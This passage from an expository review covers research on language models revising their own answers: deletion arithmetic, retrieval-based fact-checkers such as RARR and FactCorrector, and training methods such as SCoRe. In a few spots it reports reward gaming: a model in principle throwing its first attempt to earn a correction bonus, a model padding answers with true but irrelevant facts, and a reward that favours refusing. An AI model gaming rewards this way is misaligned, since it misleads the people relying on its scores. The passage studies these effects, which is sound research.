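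which approaches 100%. With such a key, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 16.5% on Humanity's Last Exam would become 32% after one pass, 55% after three and 70% after five, instead of levelling off at 26.5%. Someone who already has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Without it, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models often failed to improve.

A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that studies often overstated how well self-correction works because they used impractical setups and unfair comparisons. The same concern applies to CorrectBench, a benchmark introduced in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It compares 11 methods, most of them on about 100 questions from each of up to seven sets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine improved accuracy on all six sets with a reported result, by between 1.1 points on everyday knowledge and 22.1 points on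 GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Reflexion, which was designed for use with outside tools, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six sets when run without them.

The GPQA result deserves caution because the models' average accuracy before correction was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many first answers were probably marked wrong for some reason other than the model not knowing the answer, such as a format that the scoring program couldn't read. A second attempt in the right format would then count as a correction. Tie and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 gained little from any of these methods, which they attribute to the checking it already does while answering.

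### Repeated deletion

Deletion has no ceiling of this kind, because a deleted claim doesn't return. If each pass catches a share d of the remaining false claims and wrongly removes a share f of the true ones, then after t passes

false claims left = W × (1 − d)ᵗ, true claims left = R × (1 − f)ᵗ,

where W and R are the starting numbers. As long as d is larger than f, accuracy keeps rising, but the text keeps shrinking too.

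Gemma flagged 32% of its wrong trivia answers and 2% of its right ones. If each pass caught 32% of the remaining false claims, about 31% (0.68³) would be left after three passes and fewer than 1% after twelve. This assumes that the passes are independent, so that a false claim missed in one pass still has a 32% chance of being caught in the next.

Readings by the same model are far from independent, because each one draws on the same stored information. At temperature zero, the same prompt should produce the same verdict. Random sampling adds some variation, but a claim that the model keeps in 99% of readings will usually remain after ten.

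The table starts with 245 false and 755 true claims, the same proportion as in Gemma's answers. In the third column, the model catches half of the false claims 60% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, so the average in the first pass is still 32%.

| Passes | False claims left, if equally easy to catch | False claims left, if half are hard to catch | True claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
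| 0 | 245 | 245 | 755 |
| 1 | 167 | 167 | 740 |
| 2 | 113 | 132 | 725 |
| 3 | 77 | 116 | 711 |
| 5 | 36 | 101 | 682 |
| 10 | 5 | 81 | 617 |

The first pass gives the same results in both cases, so we can't tell from one pass which is closer to the truth. At the extreme, the model always catches the same 32% of the false claims and never the rest, so every pass after the first removes no more false claims.

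A second pass may help when claims are linked. If the first pass deletes "born in 1934" from Kordahl's biography, the claim that she finished her doctorate at 24 loses the date that supported it, and the model might then recognise that claim as doubtful. A model that learned both facts wrongly would still keep the claim about her doctorate.

### Repeated revision of long answers

Goren and colleagues applied their whole-text revision instruction up to four times to biographies and LongFact answers, each time revising the latest version. As with a single pass, they compared the resulting share of unsupported claims with that of selective abstraction at the same level of retained information. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share was with whole-text revision.

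| Model | Biographies, 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | LongFact, 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.7 | 13.0 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 | 15.8 | 11.1 | −1.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.4 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.4 | 18.5 | 22.7 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 22.5 |
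| Average | 11.2 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

The gap between self-revision and selective abstraction grew from one pass to two in all ten comparisons. This doesn't show that the second pass added false claims. The gap would also grow if the second pass deleted true and false claims in equal proportion, because the shorter text would be compared with selective abstraction at a point where that method also has fewer unsupported claims.

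The gaps do show that the second pass made poor use of the information it removed or added, because selective abstraction would have reached the same level of retention with a better result. From two passes to four, the gap widened in four comparisons and narrowed in six, so most of the change had come by the second pass.

The gaps also give a lower bound on the errors that remain. After four passes in which GPT-5.2 was asked to remove anything doubtful, at least 28.4% of the claims in its biographies still lacked support in Wikipedia.

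### Damage to the rest of the text

Most revision prompts ask the model to write out the whole text again, which gives it a new chance to alter each true claim. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges them back. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference is damage. The benchmark covers 52 fields, from recipes to crystallography, and a program written for each field compares the content of the original and final versions.

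After 20 edits, the average score for similarity to the original was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5% for GPT 5.4. The average across all 19 models was about 50%. Three details matter for revision:

- The damage was uneven. Single pairs of edits that cost at least ten points caused about 80% of the total loss, so a text can come through several passes intact and then lose a great deal in one.
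- Weaker models mostly deleted content. The strongest ones mostly altered it, which is harder for a reader to notice than a missing passage.
- Longer documents suffered more. With GPT 5.4, those of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4% after 20 edits, and those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9%.

In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7% after 100 edits. Letting models edit files with tools didn't help, although Laban and colleagues tried only basic ones. Newer models probably do better, since the score of OpenAI's models on the shorter test rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in 16 months.

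These edits restructure whole documents, so the figures overstate the harm from asking a model to delete a few doubtful claims. When a light edit is repeated, by contrast, later passes can change almost nothing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of research papers ten times each, with instructions to preserve all claims and numbers. At temperature zero, the first pass changed about 6% of the characters and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point where a pass left it unchanged, after 2.6 passes on average.

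At the default temperature, the average change closely followed an exponential curve,

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t counts from zero. The changes shrink by about 60% with each pass but level off at 0.7% of the text, because random sampling keeps producing small variations. A Gemini model that compared versions of ten abstracts preferred the last version every time and found no change in meaning. That is weak evidence that the facts survived, since Kaliutau found that AI judges often miss small changes of meaning in reworded text.

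The two experiments differ mainly in what they repeat. When the same light instruction is repeated, the model soon stops making changes, whereas a series of different, demanding edits keeps creating new opportunities for error. Laban and colleagues also found less damage when they repeated one edit than when they alternated several. A factual draft that has stopped changing can still contain errors the model doesn't correct, such as Kordahl's false birth year.

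### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of passes. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) sets a limit of three because quality levelled off after about that many. Wu, Xu and colleagues suggest stopping once the text hardly changes, after two consecutive passes that each change less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. Both rules save computation, but neither depends on whether the latest pass made the text more accurate.

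A better rule weighs the chance of fixing an error against the chance of causing one. If an answer has a probability b of being right, the expected gain from another pass is

(1 − b) × CS − b × (1 − CL).

This is positive only when b is below CS / (1 − CL + CS), the same expression as Yang and colleagues' ceiling. Wu, Shen and colleagues apply it to one answer at a time. The confidence threshold for revising depends on the task. At the rates in Stav and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite should revise an answer on Humanity's Last Exam only if the answer's chance of being right is below 26.5%, but it should revise a logic answer unless that chance is at least about 99%.

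To estimate b, Wu, Shen and colleagues have a model vote eight times on whether to accept the answer and combine the votes with Bayes' rule. This again assumes that the votes are independent, though the researchers acknowledge that repeated votes may be correlated. With Gemma's rates from the trivia experiment, one acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 75.5% to 82%. Eight independent acceptances would raise it to 98%. If the model always gives the same verdict on a given answer, the chance stays at 82% after eight acceptances.

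Their results depend heavily on the setting. Each figure is the share of word problems with a correct final answer. The prompts suit the task in the favourable setting and are deliberately mismatched to it in the other two.

| Setting | No revision | Five forced passes | Stopping rule | Keep the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatched | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
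| Llama-3-8B, mismatched | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

With mismatched prompts, the stopping rule prevented a collapse for Qwen2.5-3B, but its small advantage over no revision could be due to chance. The rule failed with Llama-3-8B, whose votes were almost unrelated to whether an answer was right. The last column shows a more cautious method that keeps the earlier version unless the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. Its results stayed close to those without revision in both mismatched settings, but it gained less in the favourable one. The stopping rule also needs up to 300 pairs of answers, from before and after a revision, that someone has marked right or wrong, so it isn't purely self-revision.

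How many deletion passes to run depends on how much a reader values true claims compared with avoiding false ones. If one false claim does as much harm as one true claim does good, another pass is worth running as long as it removes more false claims than true ones. In the deletion example, that means five passes if all the false claims are equally easy to catch, but three if half of them are hard to catch. In the harder case, the third pass removes about 16 false claims and 15 true ones.

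Cost can also end the process early. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat each pass as a purchase. If x is the current score, g(x) its value and c the cost of a pass, the best achievable value with some passes left is

V(x) = max{g(x), −c + E[V′(x′)]},

where x′ is the score after the next pass and V′ is the best value from there, with one fewer pass left. The first option is to stop and the second to continue. When gains shrink as the score rises, as they did in this study, the best policy is to stop once the score passes a threshold.

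In estimates for three models on 50 programming tasks, most of the improvement from ten rounds of revision came in the first three or four, while the cost grew steadily. The score could never fall, because the system kept the best version so far. It identified that version by running each program against a set of tests, measuring its speed and memory use, and giving zero to any program that failed. A model checking Kordahl's biography from memory has no such tests for identifying the best version.

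## Revision with outside evidence

A search engine can give a model the outside check it lacks when it revises a biography from memory. If a university's obituary page gives Ines Kordahl's birth year as 1931, a model that retrieves the page can detect that the draft's 1934 is wrong and replace it with the correct year. Replacement is the riskiest edit for a model working alone, but it can become the best one when the new claim is no longer a guess. How often this happens depends on the search query, the results and how well the model interprets them.

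### RARR

Earlier fact-checking systems mostly corrected single claims written by people. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, extended the approach to whole passages from any language model. They used PaLM, a base model from Google, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

1. PaLM reads the draft and writes questions about everything in it that needs checking, such as "When was Ines Kordahl born?" It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
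2. For each question, the system runs a Google search, cuts the pages into passages of four sentences and keeps those that a separate model ranks as most relevant.
3. PaLM takes one passage at a time and works out which answer the draft implies and which answer the passage implies. If they agree, the draft stays as it is.
4. If they disagree, PaLM names the words that need to change and rewrites the draft, altering as little else as possible. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.
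5. The system attaches a short list of the passages that best support the final text.

In one worked example, a draft includes the claim that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours, and the edit changes only that figure.

Gao and colleagues scored the results in two ways, because an editor could get perfect support by replacing the draft with a copy of the evidence. *Attribution* is the share of sentences that the retrieved passages fully support, according to human annotators. *Preservation* is zero if the annotators think the edit changed the draft's intent, and otherwise

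preservation = max(0, 1 − D/L),

where D is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements, and L is the length of the draft.

Both sentences of Kordahl's draft contain an error, so its attribution is 0% even though five of its seven claims are true. Changing 1934 to 1931 alters one of its 143 characters, and cutting the false claim about the prize removes another 41. If the search supports everything else, attribution rises to 100% and preservation is 1 − 42/143, or 71%. That cut causes nearly all of the lost preservation, so preservation has the same flaw as retention.

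The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences. Both received the same evidence. The last column is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

| Text and editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Factual answers, RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |
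| Chains of reasoning, EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Chains of reasoning, RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Dialogue replies, EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| Dialogue replies, RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 78.1% | 41.5% |

EFEC raised attribution more, but often by reducing a passage to one sentence. RARR kept most of each draft, but more than half of the sentences in every set still lacked support. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had support, preservation was still 88%, so full support does not require heavy rewriting.

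RARR also sometimes corrected an error but left other errors that followed from it. In one draft, Homer Simpson had five fingers on each hand and could therefore count to five on one hand. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion.

### The same revision with and without a search

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) measures how much outside evidence contributes by running the same revision procedure with and without it on short-answer questions. In each of up to three rounds, the model searches Google, writes down what is wrong with its answer and produces a new one. Without the search engine, the model makes up the search results itself. Each row covers 500 questions. AmbigNQ consists of ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA of questions that require combining facts from more than one article.

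| Model and questions | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| Text-Davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Text-Davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Text-Davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7% | 34.9% | 38.7% |

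Search improved all six results by 2 to 10 points over the first answer. Without search, the changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 3, and most were too small to distinguish from chance.

For long answers, the benefit depends on the subject. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, compared a reviser that receives evidence on each claim with one that relies on memory. They measured the relative gain in precision,

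G = 2 × (after − before) / (after + before).

On biographies, revision with evidence raised the scores of four open models by 0.26 to 0.46, while revision without it changed them by −0.28 to 0.27. On everyday explanations from a Reddit forum, revision from memory did almost as well as revision with evidence for three of the four models. The researchers suspect this is because the models had seen similar explanations in training. The test somewhat favours FactCorrector, because FactCorrector finds errors with the same program that scored the answers.

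Access to evidence does not guarantee improvement. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) trained an editor called FAVA to mark six types of error, from a wrong name to an invented object, and to correct or remove them using five retrieved documents. They compared it with ordinary assistants that received instructions and two examples. The figures are FActScores for biographies written by three models.

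| Editor | ChatGPT's text | Alpaca 13B's text | Alpaca 7B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT, no evidence | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT, with evidence | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B, no evidence | 52.6 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B, with evidence | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

Evidence improved both assistants' edits in every column, but in three of the six cases the edits still made the text less accurate. ChatGPT often confused the error types and marked too many statements as contradictory or subjective.

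Checking one claim at a time seems to help. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had GPT-4 summarise the abstracts of eight research papers. When it looked for false claims in the whole summary and then revised it, the average number of hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13. When it compared each sentence with the abstracts it cited, the average fell from 1.26 to 0.69. The paper does not explain why the starting figures differ, so only the directions of change are comparable.

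More recent models make fewer bad edits. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) starts from SimpleQA answers that already draw on web snippets. The system searches again with the draft answer added to the query, then asks the model to keep or revise the answer. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.3% to 73.1% for GPT-5. For Claude, the second search fixed 180 answers and spoiled 8. Adding the draft answer to the query may not have helped, since repeating the original question worked equally well in a smaller test on HotpotQA.

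The quality of the first search probably matters more than a second pass. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 in thinking mode with full web search, far higher than the snippet-based system reached even after revision.

### Deleting, substituting or rewriting

Many assistants now receive relevant documents before they write, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A reviser that checks the answer against those documents has no new information, but it can compare the two again. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied how to handle the unsupported claims found this way. They used RAGTruth, a set of answers in which human annotators marked every unsupported passage.

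A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. The system split these into 7,926 claims, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims below 50% went to three alternative repairs:

- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Substitution** puts the most similar passage from the source in its place, or deletes the claim if that passage fails a check.
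- **Rewriting** has a smaller model correct the claim, and falls back on substitution and then deletion.

Three models then judged every version. An answer counts as faulty if the judge marks even one unsupported passage in it.

| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Faulty, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
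| Faulty, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | about 75% | 80% |

The "rewriting" method deleted more claims than it rewrote. Of the 3,014 claims, it deleted 1,642, rewrote 913, and replaced the other 459 with source text.

Substitution can keep the length of a text but lose its meaning. One answer about a restaurant contained the unsupported claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." The system replaced it with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The retention measure counts this supported sentence as kept text, but the answer no longer describes the ambiance.

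The three judge models' labels differ too much to treat these percentages as error rates. Deletion lowered the share of answers that Qwen labeled faulty by 39 points, but the share that Gemma labeled faulty fell by only 4. The human annotators found errors in 80.8% of the original answers, a smaller share than any of the judges labeled faulty. Of the 176 answers that the annotators considered clean, Qwen labeled 74% faulty, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

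Qwen flagged 74% of the answers that annotators had judged clean. At that rate, even a perfect editor could not have lowered the share of flagged answers below 74%, yet deletion lowered it to 54%. Either deletion removed errors the annotators had missed, or Qwen flags shorter answers less often. The second possibility also weakens the only result consistent across all three judges, the ranking of the methods, because deletion, which scores best, leaves the least text to flag, and rewriting, which scores worst, leaves the most.

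### Searching while writing

A model can also search before it makes a claim. Fan and colleagues measured the hallucination rates of two models with and without web search on HalluHard, which requires models to cite a source for their factual claims.

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
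| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It did not help GPT-5.2 in law or Claude in programming.

Most of the remaining errors are claims whose cited source is real but does not support them. On the research questions, search reduced faulty references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Subtracting these rates from the total error rates gives the share of claims that have a correct reference but misstate its content. This share fell from 45% to 23% for Claude but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 (47% without search and 46% with it). Search can affect these claims even when their share is stable, because some claims that would have had an invented reference without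 search now have a real one that doesn't support them.

Fan and colleagues trace much of the problem to documents that the models never read. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them. Both are now older models, but the result shows why a reviser should check a source's content as well as its existence.

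### Where checking goes wrong

An error survives if the system doesn't search for evidence about the claim that contains it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts and found that the search questions covered every point in more than 80% of them. Screening whole answers before checking individual claims can miss more errors. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study, the detector failed to flag 203 of the 943 answers in which annotators had found errors, so the system never checked the claims in those answers.

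The wording of a query can also bias a search towards evidence that supports the draft. One of Gao and colleagues' drafts included the claim that California grows the most peaches in the United States. A search for that sentence found an article that supported it, but a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

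Even with a good query, the search may not return the right document. Mishra and colleagues varied the evidence they gave FAVA for editing biographies written by Alpaca 13B. The biographies scored 42.5 without editing, 44.2 with one retrieved document, 47.0 with five, and 50.1 when the five included the introduction to the subject's Wikipedia article. Obvious claims can also be hard to confirm. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", which few web pages state.

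A relevant document can be wrong or out of date. RARR counts a claim as supported if any source backs it, even if others contradict it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested whether conflicting documents would lead FactCorrector to change true claims. They gave it 100 true claims, each with some documents that supported it and others that conflicted with it. According to an AI judge, the corrected version no longer matched the original claim in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. A reviser without evidence can't be misled by documents, although it made plenty of other mistakes on the same claims.

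Even when the source is right, the model may misread it. A draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed the original broadcaster to MeTV. CounterRefine made a similar mistake when asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977. The right answer was the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the system found text about the government behind the appointment and changed the answer to Indira Gandhi. Huang and Deng accept a revision only if its wording overlaps with the cited evidence, but a misread name passes that test because it appears in the evidence.

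Misreading can also make a checker reject claims that the source supports. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study, the Qwen checker ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88. At the 50% threshold, it caught 86% of the claims annotators had marked as unsupported, but annotators had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. The system therefore edited 83.5% of the clean answers. George and Stuhlmüller agreed with GPT-4 every time it judged a claim supported, but only two thirds of the time when it judged a claim unsupported.

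Human reviewers who checked 30 of FactCorrector's revisions found that it had corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the right ones. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones, so on average a revision corrected about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 true claims.

Some claims are neither supported nor contradicted by any document. No record mentions Kordahl's national science prize, but probably no web page states that she never won one. RARR tends to keep such claims, so the prize would stay. FactCorrector marks them for removal, which would delete the prize but also a true detail that appeared only in an undigitised newspaper. On a measure that combines precision and recall, FAVA scored 17 out of 100 for detecting invented things in ChatGPT's text and 55 for detecting wrong names and dates. Showing that something does not exist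 can require searching far more than five documents. When the search finds nothing, the reviser has to use its own confidence to decide whether to keep, weaken or delete the claim.

### What the evidence costs

Rereading a whole text without evidence takes one extra call to the model. CounterRefine takes only slightly more work because it handles a single short answer. It adds one model call and two or three searches compared with answering from one search.

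The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of claims. If RARR wrote one question for each of the seven claims in Kordahl's biography and kept one passage per question, it would run seven searches and call PaLM about eleven times, with three calls to write questions, seven to compare answers and one to correct the year. FactCorrector compares each claim with the documents retrieved for all the claims. With three different documents per claim, it would make 7 × 21 = 147 comparisons in one pass, and it may run several passes.

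Searches cost little. Fan and colleagues' checking program, which searches up to five times per claim, spent about 11 US cents on searches for roughly 120 claims. Most of the program's cost came from running the model that read the results, and the total was about a third of the cost of using OpenAI's own search agent.

A reviser could save money by searching only for the claims it already rates as doubtful. But that would bring back the main weakness of unaided revision, because the reviser would never check the false claims it rates as true.

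## Models trained or built to revise

Nearly all the methods described so far use prompts, searches or other programs to revise a draft, and leave the model that wrote it unchanged. Developers can also change the model itself by training it to correct its answers, having it reason before it answers, or replacing left-to-right generation with a process that can change words it has already generated.

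### Why imitating corrections fails

An obvious way to teach correction is to train a model on examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model solved each problem, then saw its solution with a message that it might contain an error, and made a second attempt. The table shows the results of several kinds of training. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

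| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
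| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Examples of successful corrections always begin with a wrong answer, so a model trained on them doesn't learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both attempts are right led the models to make trivial edits or none. In the fifth row, the second attempt never changed whether an answer was right.

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. Second, a model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its answers or by getting the first one right and repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more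 likely, also led the model to repeat its first answer.

### How SCoRe rewards a correction

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, makes repetition less rewarding. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two attempts, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training has two stages:

1. **Improve only the second attempt.** The reward is r₂, minus a large penalty if the probabilities of the first answers move away from the original model's. The first answers therefore stay about as good as they were, and the model can earn more only by improving on them.
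2. **Improve both attempts.** The reward is r₁ + r₂ plus a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), where α is ideally above 1. A smaller penalty still keeps the model near its starting point.

With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. A model could in principle exploit this by getting the first attempt wrong. This did not appear to happen on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Removing the first stage of training cut the gain from the second attempt from 4.4 percentage points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6.

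On MATH, SCoRe turned an 11.2-point loss in accuracy between attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The model mainly learned when not to revise. Even after training, it corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers.

In Yang and colleagues' formula for repeated correction, these rates raise the maximum accuracy from 24% to 86%. The formula assumes the rates stay constant, but Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, so later rounds may work less well.

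On code, the model did learn to fix more. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The second attempt corrected a wrong first answer on 15.2% of all tasks, compared with 7.9% before training. Skill at correcting another model's errors doesn't guarantee self-correction. A model that had imitated paired solutions was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its second attempts at its own programs were slightly worse than its first.

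SCoRe needs an answer key or program tests during training but not afterwards. It suits mathematics because, as Kumar and colleagues argue, models often have the knowledge to solve a problem but fail to use it. A model trained this way on people with known birth years might learn to leave correct years alone, but not to supply years it had never seen.

### Rewards for accurate long answers

No answer key lists everything true about a person, so rewards for long answers rely on automatic fact-checking. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program called VeriScore, which checks claims with Google Search much as SAFE does. It took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the reward is

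F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B,

where B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

Without the relevance term, a model could score well by making true statements that are irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked about Leon Wildes, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

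The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of reasoning and then applied different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged which answers were more helpful.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
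| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version with the most accurate and detailed answers was also the least helpful. With the relevance term instead of the detail term, the model made 11 fewer unsupported claims per answer and over five more supported ones, so the drop in unsupported claims did not come just from saying less. The model is unlikely to have learned many of the facts in the tests from about 7,000 training prompts, so it more likely became better at recalling and choosing facts it already had.

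There is little sign that the model corrected itself more. Another Llama model labelled the strategies in the first model's reasoning, and summarising, explaining, defining and comparing were prominent, whereas reasoning about mathematics and code relies more on checking and backtracking. The figures depend on automatic checks, since no human verified the claims.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, and here the gain clearly came from saying less. A whole answer earns 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. Each score then counts relative to other answers to the same prompt:

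advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

If one biography out of four passes, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training makes the passing biography more likely and the others less likely.

This reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 20 claims earns the reward 36% of the time, compared with 60% for one with 10 claims. For short questions, "I don't know" always earns 1, so refusing earns more on average than even an answer that is 99% certain to be correct. A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers would still favour answering at 99% certainty, unless the penalty were very large. During training, a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model prevents constant refusal. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

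With a suitable penalty, the number of claims in biographies by Qwen3-8B fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). False claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. The model had become much better at leaving out what it didn't know, but it knew no more than before. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

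Because the checker detects only contradictions, it would probably miss Kordahl's invented prize. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers for making true claims and for covering a prepared list of facts. This discourages short answers and avoids searching during training.

### Reasoning before answering

The models in both studies reason before they answer. A reasoning model can write "born in 1934" in its reasoning, reconsider it and leave it out of the answer. Tsui's result with the word "Wait" suggests that pausing to reconsider can prompt corrections, at least in mathematics.

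In early reasoning models, though, this did not make long factual answers more accurate. On the same six sets of questions, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found support for 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. The figures for QwQ-32B and its counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B, were 38.3% and 51.4%. QwQ included more supported claims per answer than Qwen2.5, but R1 included fewer than V3.

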